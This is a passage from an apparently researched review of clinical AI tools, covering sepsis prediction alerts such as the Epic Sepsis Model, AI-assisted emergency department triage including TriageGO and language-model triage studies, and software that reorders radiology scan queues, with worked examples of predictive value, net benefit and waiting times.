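The sensitivity and specificity in these calculations usually come from elsewhere, often the vendor's test sites, and may not hold at the buyer's hospital.

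Case mix is the most obvious reason. If the imaginary tool moves to a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 admissions have sepsis, the low threshold produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. The PPV falls from 25% to 14% even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. In practice, they change too. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic model at four US health systems. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and worse at specialist referral centers, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins during the stay.

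Hospitals also differ in what staff record and when, and a model can use only what has been entered. Epic's developers advise against relying on the new model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the same software may be less useful at a hospital that takes longer to draw blood and run the test. Across the four systems, this restriction excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of the stays with sepsis.

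The most misleading inputs are those that reveal what the clinician already suspects. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and much of its apparent accuracy came from doctors' existing suspicions. Such inputs also make a model depend on one hospital's habits. Where surgeons routinely give antibiotics before operations, for instance, an antibiotic order is much weaker evidence of sepsis.

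A model can keep most of its accuracy when it moves to a new hospital. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a study of a model for delirium (sudden confusion) that moved from one Mount Sinai hospital in New York to another without retraining. Its AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, and its PPV was higher at the new site (25.9% against 19.4%). The two hospitals belong to the same health system, though, so this was a fairly easy test.

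### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2021 to 2026

The first Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a tool that performed worse outside its developer's tests. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

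At the threshold the researchers tested, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the septic patients, for a sensitivity of 33%. The PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. At a p of 10%, these counts give a net benefit of about 4 per 1,000 hospitalizations, compared with 66 for a perfect tool.

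Many of the correct alerts were also redundant. Only 183 of them concerned septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one in 38 flagged hospitalizations.

The Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis alert, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on a different definition of sepsis and its timing. That is generous to Epic, because hospitals buy a sepsis alert to find cases their doctors have not yet noticed, and Epic's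 figures did not measure how well it does this.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organizations still had the original. When Wong and colleagues, a group that includes Singh, compared the two versions, the new one was better on every measure at all four health systems. They set the threshold at each system to catch 60% of cases, with these results:

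| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patient visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The top row is the best argument against copying another hospital's threshold. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, yet the scores they needed still ranged from 14 to 37. At a threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital also can't guess its PPV from how common sepsis is, since MetroHealth had a higher PPV than Michigan even though its sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's.

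The new model is better than the original, whose PPV was only 7% to 14% at 60% sensitivity. It also performed much better when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The study may still somewhat overstate the new model's performance, because the model was already sending alerts and could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. They found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large overstatement unlikely. They did not study whether patient outcomes improved.

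Tuttle and colleagues avoided that problem by testing the second version while its output was hidden from staff. They used it without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals, with the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Counting each of 31,951 hospitalizations once, they found a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

But that count leaves out repeat alerts, and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers assessed predictions hour by hour, and counted one as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours, the PPV was about 4%, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. A team that puts p at 10% would benefit from the tool according to the count per hospitalization, but would be better off without it according to the hourly count. The hourly count is closer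 to what staff experience if every alert reaches them, while the count per hospitalization is more useful if the first alert puts the patient on a watch list and later ones add no work.

Muting repeat alerts can make an alert system less accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the threshold with muting switched on.

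### Whether a more complex score is worth having

A Danish study suggests that, for most patients, a machine-learned model would not do much better than a standard score a hospital already uses. The study attracted attention in November 2026, after publication in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The preprint, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, covers 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals and compares NEWS with a learned model for predicting death within 24 hours. The learned model used laboratory results, age, sex and medical history as well as vital signs.

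The learned model had a higher AUC (0.932 versus 0.902), but its net benefit advantage was at most 1.8 additional correct identifications per 10,000 patients at any risk threshold the researchers examined.

*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the published version gives this figure as 1.9. The learned model's advantage was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more. The overall gain is small, presumably because few patients score that high. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable.

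This advice is sensible, but the study used old records. Nobody acted on the predictions, so it can't show whether identifying patients correctly would have saved lives. Some of the deaths were probably expected, and a model that predicts them well may be no better at detecting treatable sepsis.

The study also tested a shortened NEWS without blood pressure and temperature, which would save about three minutes per patient encounter, according to the preprint. Dropping both measurements led to 0.1 fewer correct identifications per 10,000 for low-risk patients and 60.2 fewer for high-risk patients. However, staff need both measurements to calculate a patient's full NEWS in the first place. Temperature also matters for sepsis in a way that a study of deaths may not capture.

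Limiting alerts to high-risk patients does not guarantee a better PPV either. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, alerts had a lower PPV in patients over 69 than in those under 34 (13.7% against 22.9%), even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%). This was because the threshold of 25 wrongly flagged nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis, but fewer than 1% of the younger ones. A hospital that limits an alert to high-risk patients has to reset the threshold using data from those patients alone.

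## Ranking patients in the emergency department

A triage tool has to place every arriving patient at one of five levels, so it needs several thresholds, whereas a sepsis alert needs only one. The triage tool also has less information to use, because usually nobody has drawn blood yet and the nurse may have only a few minutes with each patient.

### Why level 3 causes trouble

*Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* lists the questions nurses answer when they use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI): whether the patient may need a life-saving intervention, whether the patient can safely wait for a physician, and how many resources the patient will need. A patient who needs life-saving treatment is level 1, and one who cannot safely wait is level 2. The nurse sorts everyone else by the number of kinds of resources they will need, such as laboratory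 tests, scans and intravenous drugs. Patients who need two or more kinds are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Very abnormal vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

The resource count predicts how much work a patient will require better than it predicts how much danger the patient is in. The feverish 74-year-old on warfarin will probably need laboratory tests and intravenous fluids, and a healthy 25-year-old woman with a kidney stone needs a scan and an intravenous painkiller. Both are therefore level 3 and wait in the same queue, although he may be developing sepsis and she will almost certainly go home the same day.

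More than half of US patients are assigned to level 3, according to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows how mixed this group is, using figures from the Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York for 2019 to 2024.

| ESI level | Visits | Share admitted to hospital | Share of all admissions |
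|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,088 | 64.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 363,734 | 38.6% | 45% |
| 3 | 985,946 | 16.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 367,072 | 1.9% | 2% |
| 5 | 47,136 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The hospitals admitted only one in six level 3 patients, but those they admitted made up half of all admissions. The level does not help a nurse in a full waiting room identify which level 3 patients will be admitted. Two nurses who evaluate the same patient also sometimes disagree on the level, as Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) notes.

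### How TriageGO arrives at a level

TriageGO, the ranking tool that Levin and colleagues describe, originated at Johns Hopkins. Its developers wanted to help nurses confidently identify more low-risk patients and place fewer of them in the middle group.

The software uses the usual triage information to predict critical care (death in the hospital or a stay in intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. Surgery counts if it happens within 12 hours of the department's decision on where the patient goes next. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) identifies the method as a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each built from a different sample of past visits. The algorithms are fitted separately for each hospital.

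Suppose a hospital assigns level 2 to patients with at least a 10% chance of critical care or at least a 10% chance of emergency surgery. (All numbers here are invented.) The software estimates that the 74-year-old has a 3% chance of critical care, a 1% chance of emergency surgery and a 55% chance of admission. The first two are both below 10%, so the tool uses his chance of admission, which puts him at level 3. If his blood pressure were low, his chance of critical care might rise to 15%, and the tool would recommend level 2 whatever his chance of admission. The woman with the kidney stone, who has perhaps a 5% chance of admission, might get level 4.

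TriageGO keeps the ESI's five levels, but below level 2 it replaces the resource count with the probability of admission. A patient who needs two kinds of resources and will then go home is level 3 under the ESI but may be level 4 under TriageGO. This is probably a large part of why the tool places fewer patients in level 3. Nurses need to know about this difference before they start using the tool, or they will spend their first weeks correcting recommendations that it is designed to make.

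The explanation on the screen comes from a method called Shapley Additive Explanations. It takes the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. If the average chance of admission is 18%, the man's age might add 17 percentage points, his fever 12 and his irregular heartbeat 8, for a total of 55%. The software then turns these contributions into plain language. This seems right, since Hong and colleagues found that clinicians consider technical charts a burden and prefer written summaries that match clinical guidelines.

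An explanation of this kind shows the nurse what moved the score, but not whether the score is correct. It also leaves out anything the software never received. The listed inputs do not include gray skin, sweating, or a wife's report that her husband isn't making sense. These limits are the best reason for leaving the final triage level to the nurse. At the three departments that Levin and colleagues studied, nurses recorded whether they agreed with the recommendation and assigned their own level.

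### What changed at three emergency departments

The main evidence for TriageGO is a study of 174,648 visits, in which Andrew Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before each department installed the tool with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
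| Critical-care patients recognized at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that high-acuity patients moved to critical care more than two hours sooner. Recognition of patients who needed emergency surgery did not change.

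The most encouraging result is that nurses recognized more critical-care patients while placing a smaller share of patients in the top two triage levels. Lowering the threshold for those levels would have raised both figures. Nurses still missed about one critical-care patient in six.

The study had no control group, so other changes may explain some of the effects attributed to the tool. The 180 days before and the 180 days after also fell in different seasons. The rollout ran from May 2021 to April 2023, and for a department that started in April or May, the study would be comparing mostly winter patients with mostly summer ones. The earliest baseline period also fell during the pandemic, when the mix of people going to hospital was unusual.

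A change in the patients can't easily explain the whole shift between levels, though. The departments had 7,840 more visits after the change, and nurses placed 12,366 more patients at levels 4 and 5. Even if every additional visit was for something minor, the extra visits would account for all but about 4,500 of those patients. The tool probably changed how nurses used the scale. Whether the change was safe is less clear, because the researchers did not follow patients after the emergency department, so the study would not show if someone went home from the fast track and got worse two days later.

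Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, and those who often disagreed did worse. A nurse who always agreed would score the same as the tool, so the first group must have improved on the tool's recommendations when it disagreed. On balance, the second group overruled recommendations it should have accepted.

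Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision support). Nobody assigned nurses to agree or disagree, so the pattern doesn't show that nurses should agree more. It could appear even if none of them looked at the screen. If the tool is right on 80% of yes-or-no judgments, a nurse who works independently and is right 90% of the time will agree with it on 74% of patients, while one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. The better nurse agrees more often because both the nurse and the tool are usually right. Setting a target for agreement could discourage correct disagreements as well as mistaken ones. It would be more useful for managers to review the overruled recommendations with the nurses who disagree most.

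The people who evaluated the tool also had a stake in it. Levin co-founded the company that sold TriageGO, and Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company, later bought it. Beckman Coulter belongs to Danaher, where Levin and two co-authors on the economic study now work. The maker also funded the clinical study. These ties don't make the results wrong, but an independent group should repeat the study, preferably with some departments getting the tool later and serving as controls until then.

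The economic study calls for the same caution. Levin and colleagues found that revenue rose by $15.4 million, mostly because visits rose by 9.6%. They estimate that $12.6 million of that was extra margin if a hospital's costs are largely fixed, but only $0.9 million if each additional visit costs as much as the average one. For a tool that speeds up a full department by 5%, the break-even price is $66.02 per visit under the first assumption and $4.69 under the second.

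In the model, a 5% gain in speed lets a department see 5% more patients. Visits rose by nearly twice that, so some of the growth probably had another cause. A department that already sees everyone who comes gains no revenue from working faster, though it may save on overtime and agency staff.

### The Istanbul trial

Few studies examine how AI triage affects patients. The systematic review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* included only six, published between 2020 and 2025. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) appears to report a large trial with a big effect on deaths, which would matter a great deal given how few studies there are.

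The study took place over 23 days in late 2024 at a busy public hospital in Istanbul. It divided 18,000 adults equally among Infermedica (a commercial AI system that asks about symptoms and suggests an urgency category), the ESI, and the Manchester Triage System, a five-level scale common in Europe. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system and 39% lower than with the ESI. Complications occurred in 4.4% of patients triaged with Infermedica, 7.2% with the ESI and 10.3% with the Manchester system.

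In an ordinary trial, a computer assigns each patient to a group on arrival, before anyone knows what will happen to them. Boğa describes a program that selected eligible patients from the hospital's records and then assigned them to groups, balancing the groups by age and sex. The study excluded patients who came back during the 23 days or whom the hospital later transferred. Nobody could have known either fact when the patient first reached the triage desk, so it is unclear how nurses knew which scale to use for each patient.

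The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after collection of the visit data had ended, and waived consent, reasoning that the study involved no intervention beyond standard care. But Turkish hospitals normally use a three-color scale, and the nurses had taken 24 hours of training to use three other systems. Boğa also describes the patients as randomized but the study as observational.

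The groups do not look balanced either. The study classed 9.9% of the Infermedica patients as "poor risk", compared with 10.2% of the ESI patients and 20.0% of the Manchester patients. With 6,000 patients in each group, random assignment would almost never produce a gap that large. The Manchester group may have been sicker from the start, which would explain at least part of its higher death rate. Or the triage system may have influenced the risk label, in which case the label cannot show whether the groups were comparable. The definition of "poor risk" also includes patients who needed immediate intervention, whom the study was supposed to have excluded.

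The software also seems unlikely to have saved so many lives. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes for a doctor with Infermedica and 35 minutes with the Manchester system. Twenty minutes can matter in a cardiac arrest or a major hemorrhage, but the study excluded such patients. Among the rest, seeing a doctor 20 minutes sooner could not plausibly prevent more than half of deaths.

The implied number of deaths is also a problem. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is narrow, from 0.32 to 0.47, which by a rough calculation requires about 500 deaths in the Infermedica and Manchester groups combined. That would mean more than 4% of those patients died before leaving the emergency department, while in most departments the figure is well below 1%, even with the sickest patients included.

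Other numbers in the paper are inconsistent. Two physicians checked 300 charts from each group for triage errors, and the reported error rates were 0.93%, 2.17% and 2.70%. No whole number of charts out of 300 gives any of these rates. Satisfaction scores ranged from 8 to 10 in one group, 7 to 9 in the next and 6 to 8 in the last. In each group, the spread was almost exactly what it would be if equal numbers of patients had chosen each of the three scores, which rarely happens in real surveys. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in preparing the tables, but hospitals should give the trial no weight until someone independent has checked the patient-level records.

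### Whether nurses' predictions add to a model's

Nover and colleagues' evidence is much easier to trust. They compared nurses' predictions of admission with a machine-learning model's for 46,912 visits over two months in 2024, and the model's predictions did not affect care. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* says the work spanned a seven-hospital system, while Nover and colleagues count six hospitals and 574 nurses.

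| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, threshold of 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Model, threshold of 50% | 86.7% | 45.3% | 77.1% |
| Nurses and model combined | 86.2% | not given | not given |

The combined prediction was slightly less accurate than the model at the 50% threshold. But accuracy is again a poor measure, because predicting that everyone would go home would have been 81% accurate, almost as accurate as the nurses, and the most accurate version of the model missed more than half of the admissions. At the 30% threshold, the model had both higher sensitivity and higher PPV than the nurses, which is better evidence that it was the stronger predictor.

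The finding that nurses added nothing is weaker than it sounds because the model's inputs already included the nurse's written notes and the ESI level the nurse had assigned, which was among the model's strongest individual predictors. The study therefore compared a nurse's yes-or-no judgment with a model that used both the nurse's assessment and the patient's history.

Second, the researchers combined the predictions by a simple vote, with more than half of the votes needed for admission. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, the nurse could veto an admission that the model predicted but could not add one that it missed. The vote also ignored how sure the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a simple score overall but better when they were confident. Cameron and colleagues suggested letting nurses overrule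 the score only when they were certain, an idea that still deserves a proper test.

None of this shows that a model should set triage levels. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* points out that the ESI exists mainly to prioritize care, not to predict who will be admitted. Someone with a broken hip will need a bed but can often wait a while for a doctor, while someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment at once and may go home that evening. At Mount Sinai, more than a third of level 1 patients were not admitted. An admission model is better suited to estimating how many beds the wards will need.

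### Language models on real triage records

A language model reads the nurse's notes and proposes a triage level. Researchers usually score it with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with a reference rating and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These studies use the quadratic version, which counts a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used all 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German university emergency department over five months. Agreement with the nurses' ESI levels ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that took the model through the decision in structured steps reached the top of that range. The researchers concluded that this kind of prompting seemed to matter more than the model's size or design. A hospital should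 therefore test the product with the vendor's prompts in place, because results for the underlying model may not carry over.

Repeating the test gave substantially different output in 23% of cases, so a patient's place in the triage queue could depend on which attempt the nurse saw. The models were also overconfident. For the worst model, stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by an average of 36 percentage points, which is the gap between a stated confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 54%. A nurse can't use such unreliable confidence ratings to decide which suggestions to check.

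*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Hjaltadóttir and Kofos, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, where emergency physicians had assigned Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed most with the physicians, with a kappa of 0.467 and the same level in 61.7% of cases. ChatGPT-5 Instant agreed least, with a kappa of 0.176. The other models were ChatGPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3 and Grok 4.0. Accuracy varied by specialty and reached 81% for eye complaints, which are usually easy to identify.

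In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) got much better results by giving a model reference material. Their system, built on DeepSeek-V3, first summarizes the nurse's notes. It then selects up to two relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and searches 3,000 other visits to the same hospital for similar patients. It makes separate provisional recommendations from the general category definitions, the guidelines and the similar cases, then reconciles the three and explains its choice. The process takes about a minute per patient.

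In 80% of 236 visits, the system chose the triage level that senior nurses had agreed on, compared with 54% for the same model without retrieval. Its kappa was 0.90, about the same as the agreement between two of the senior nurses (0.89). Overtriage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%, and undertriage stayed below 2%. Some of this gain may come from learning the hospital's habits, since the retrieved cases included the levels its own nurses had assigned. That is useful to the hospital, but another hospital would need to supply its own cases and test the system again.

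The models in the Greek and Hong Kong studies date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the low scores in those studies shouldn't count as evidence against a product built on a current model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer group that included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 3.0. It used 50 written cases of urological emergencies, such as a twisted testicle, but cases written for a test are tidier than real triage notes. Newer models still need testing for unstable answers and misplaced confidence, which an average accuracy score can hide.

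### What counts as the right level

Benning and colleagues scored the models against the nurses who had triaged the patients. This method is convenient because every visit already has a rating, but it means that no model can score better than the nurses. If a nurse wrongly gives a patient low priority and the model ranks the patient higher, the model's score falls. The main reason to buy such a tool is to catch mistakes in triage, but a high kappa shows only that the tool will seldom disagree with the staff.

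Wong and Wong checked the system against what happened to patients as well as against the nurses' ratings. Of 130 patients who turned out to need hospital admission, substantial acute treatment or more, the triage nurses had put 117 in the three most urgent categories and the system put 124 there. Among the 96 patients with milder problems, the nurses correctly gave 78 a low priority and the system 77. A study that used only the nurses' ratings as its standard would have counted the system as wrong whenever it correctly rated a patient as more urgent than the nurses had.

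The difference is seven patients at one hospital. On a measure that gave more weight to dangerous errors, the system's advantage over the nurses was not statistically significant. Only 13 patients had a life-threatening course, and neither the nurses nor the system put any of them in the two lowest categories, so the study provides little evidence about the worst kind of error. Still, those seven patients matter more than the kappa of 0.90, because urgent patients at that hospital typically waited about 32 minutes in 2024, and nonurgent ones about four hours.

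Another option is to have senior clinicians rate each case without seeing the original triage level. Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, did this with three emergency physicians in Lille, France. The physicians initially disagreed on 24% of cases, so the reference itself is uncertain. The best of three models matched their final rating in 90% of cases, and the triage nurses matched it far less often.

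The 90% accuracy figure is weak evidence for a buyer because it combines results from the patients the model learned from with results from those held back for testing. The model was right every time on the first group, which made up 80% of the patients, and only about half the time on the second. The study also covered only 657 of 73,236 visits, those that a few volunteer nurses had recorded.

Patient outcomes are an imperfect reference for judging triage, because good triage changes them. If a nurse correctly ranks a patient as level 1, the patient may be treated in time and recover quickly, which can look like overtriage in the records. A sound evaluation uses both outcomes and blinded expert ratings, and it reports undertriage separately so that a few dangerous errors are not overlooked among many harmless ones.

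News coverage often confuses ranking patients with diagnosing them. AInauten's *AI outperforms doctors in Harvard trial of emergency triage diagnoses* presents a Harvard study as a success in triage, although the study measured how accurately AI named the patient's illness. The most likely diagnosis does not always show how urgently a patient needs care. If a man with chest pain has a 90% chance of indigestion and a 10% chance of a heart attack, indigestion is the best single diagnosis, but he should be seen at once because of the possible heart attack. Urgency can also differ between patients with the same diagnosis. A urinary infection is more urgent in a feverish 74-year-old than in a healthy student.

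A diagnosis study may also give the software information that a triage nurse would not have. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* raises this objection to an earlier test, in which a language model chose the sicker of two patients using clinical notes written after triage. A buyer should ask when staff recorded each piece of information in the vendor's test, and disregard any result that depends on something the nurse could not have known when assigning the triage level.

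## Reordering the queue of scans waiting to be read

Once a patient has been scanned, the images wait in a second queue for a radiologist to read them. Radiologists usually work through the list by urgency and then by arrival. The doctor who orders the scan sets its urgency before seeing the images, so a scan that shows a bleed can be marked "routine" and wait for hours.

Triage software checks a scan before the radiologist reads it. Most products look for a single finding, such as bleeding in the brain, a blocked large brain artery or a clot in the lungs. The scanner sends the images to the program, which gives a yes or no within minutes. A yes may move the scan up the radiologist's list, put a mark beside it or send an alert to the treating team's phones. The FDA had cleared more than 87 of these products by late 2025, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts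 Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The products count as medical devices because they analyze images.

The radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not, so a wrong flag wastes time but should not lead to a wrong diagnosis, provided that radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before. Unflagged scans need that care because a program that searches for bleeding will not report a tumor, and it also misses some bleeds. The 12 cleared bleed detectors that Mastrianni and colleagues examined had an average sensitivity of 93.6% and specificity of 93.4%, so they missed about one bleed in 16. The review *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) describes a study of 5,965 head scans in which the software found two bleeds that radiologists had missed, while radiologists found 59 that the software had missed.

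### Ten scans and one bleed

Suppose the 74-year-old on warfarin falls on the ward and hits his head. His scan shows a bleed, and doctors can start reversing the warfarin as soon as they know about it. But his scan is seventh in a queue of ten, and one radiologist is reading them all, spending six minutes on each.

| Situation | Wait without the tool | Wait with the tool | Effect for him |
|---|---|---|---|
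| His scan moves to the front | 36 min | 0 min | 36 min saved |
| Two false alarms go ahead of his flagged scan | 36 min | 12 min | 24 min saved |
| Only two scans are waiting, and his moves from second to first | 6 min | 0 min | 6 min saved |
| The software misses his bleed and flags the ninth and tenth scans | 36 min | 48 min | 12 min lost |

When a patient's scan moves from seventh place to the front of the queue, the six scans that were ahead of it each wait six minutes longer, and the three behind it are unaffected. The delays add up to 36 minutes, the same as the time he gains. The total wait is unchanged, so reordering is worthwhile if reading his scan 36 minutes sooner matters more than a six-minute delay for each of the other six.

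Two false alarms in a list this short would be bad luck, because at a specificity of 93.4%, nine scans without a bleed produce an average of 0.6 false alarms.

If the patient's scan is the only one waiting, the tool saves no time. Extra radiologists also reduce how much time it can save. With three reading at once, his scan would wait only 12 minutes without the tool, so the tool could save at most 12 minutes.

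### What a missed bleed costs

In the last row of the table, he would have been better off without the tool. On a real list, new scans also keep arriving, and each one the software flags goes ahead of his.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, a team at FDA, include this cost in their formula for the average wait of patients who have the condition:

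Average wait = sensitivity × wait if flagged + (1 − sensitivity) × wait if missed

In one example, a radiologist spends an average of 10 minutes on each scan and interrupts an unflagged scan to read one that the tool flags. One scan in ten shows the condition, and the tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 40 minutes without the tool. With the tool, flagged scans wait an average of about 2 minutes and unflagged scans about 49. The average for patients with the condition is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 49, or roughly 4 minutes. The tool shortens their average wait by about 36 minutes, but the one in 20 it misses waits about 9 minutes longer.

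If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, scans wait about 4 minutes without the tool, and the tool saves about 3 of those minutes. Thompson and colleagues report savings of about 2 minutes in the quiet department and about an hour in the busy one. The hour looks too high, since the average wait there was only 40 minutes without the tool, but the tool still saves much more time in the busy department.

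Reordering the queue can shorten the average wait for a report but lengthen the longest wait. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays using data from a Hamburg hospital. For patients with a collapsed lung, reordering cut the average time to a report from 80 minutes to 36. The longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the software missed 18% of these patients and left them at the back of the list. Setting the software to miss only 5% raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, and the longest time grew to 1,293 minutes.

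In the simulation, a rule that moved any X-ray to the front after a maximum wait worked better. The longest time fell to 979 minutes, while the average rose only from 36 minutes to 39. Hospitals should ask for this rule in any product that reorders a list.

Reordering can also delay patients with a different emergency. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated software that checks only for blocked brain arteries, with one radiologist who was busy 80% of the time and took half an hour per scan. At the setting that helped patients with blocked arteries most, those with a bleed under the skull waited up to about 15 minutes longer. When the software flagged many more scans, that delay grew to about 50 minutes. These are close to worst-case figures, because a second radiologist would shorten every wait. Adding a tool for bleeds will help those patients but may delay others whose condition still has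 no tool.

### Marking a scan or moving it

Some products only notify the radiologist, who may be busy with another scan and not look. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (Bhalla and O'Connor, 2021) comments on a study at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, where researchers delivered the same bleed detector's results in three ways between 2017 and 2019. Neither a pop-up on a side monitor nor a mark in the reading list affected waiting times. Once the department used the mark to reorder the list, flagged scans waited about 12 minutes and unflagged ones between 15 and 16.

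That gap of three or four minutes slightly overstates the benefit, because reordering also delays the unflagged scans. The gain was largest for routine scans. Waiting made up more than 90% of the time it took to report them, according to Health Imaging.

A larger study, *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024), also found no benefit from a pop-up. It followed 9,954 head scans at one center in 2021, first without the software's help and then with it. Reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without it and 149.9 with it, and radiologists were no better at finding bleeds. The researchers acknowledged that the pop-up was not connected to the reading list, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage*. The study is good evidence against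 that pop-up, but it did not test reordering, and the software has had five years to improve since 2021.

Notifying radiologists of the software's findings sometimes speeds up their response. *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (2020) describes a trial that randomly showed or hid the software's positive results for 620 emergency head scans. Radiologists reported bleeds sooner when they could see the results. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* summarizes another study. Reports took 60 minutes before the software was introduced and 63 after, but the time until radiologists told the treating doctors about an acute bleed, which matters more for the patient, fell from 73 minutes to 58.

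Whether there is a long wait to cut probably explains much of the disagreement. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021) gives the median time before a radiologist opened a head scan at one academic center, where a pop-up announced flagged scans:

| Patient's location | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 16 min | 14 min |
| Hospital ward | 298 min | 298 min |
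| Outpatient clinic | 326 min | 35 min |

Emergency scans were already near the front of the queue, so the software could save little time. Outpatient scans waited much longer, so flagging could save hours, but only 39 of them were flagged. The result for ward patients is disappointing because their scans waited almost as long as outpatients' scans, which left plenty of time to save. Flagged ward scans waited 352 minutes on average, compared with 390 for unflagged ones, and the typical flagged scan still waited five hours.

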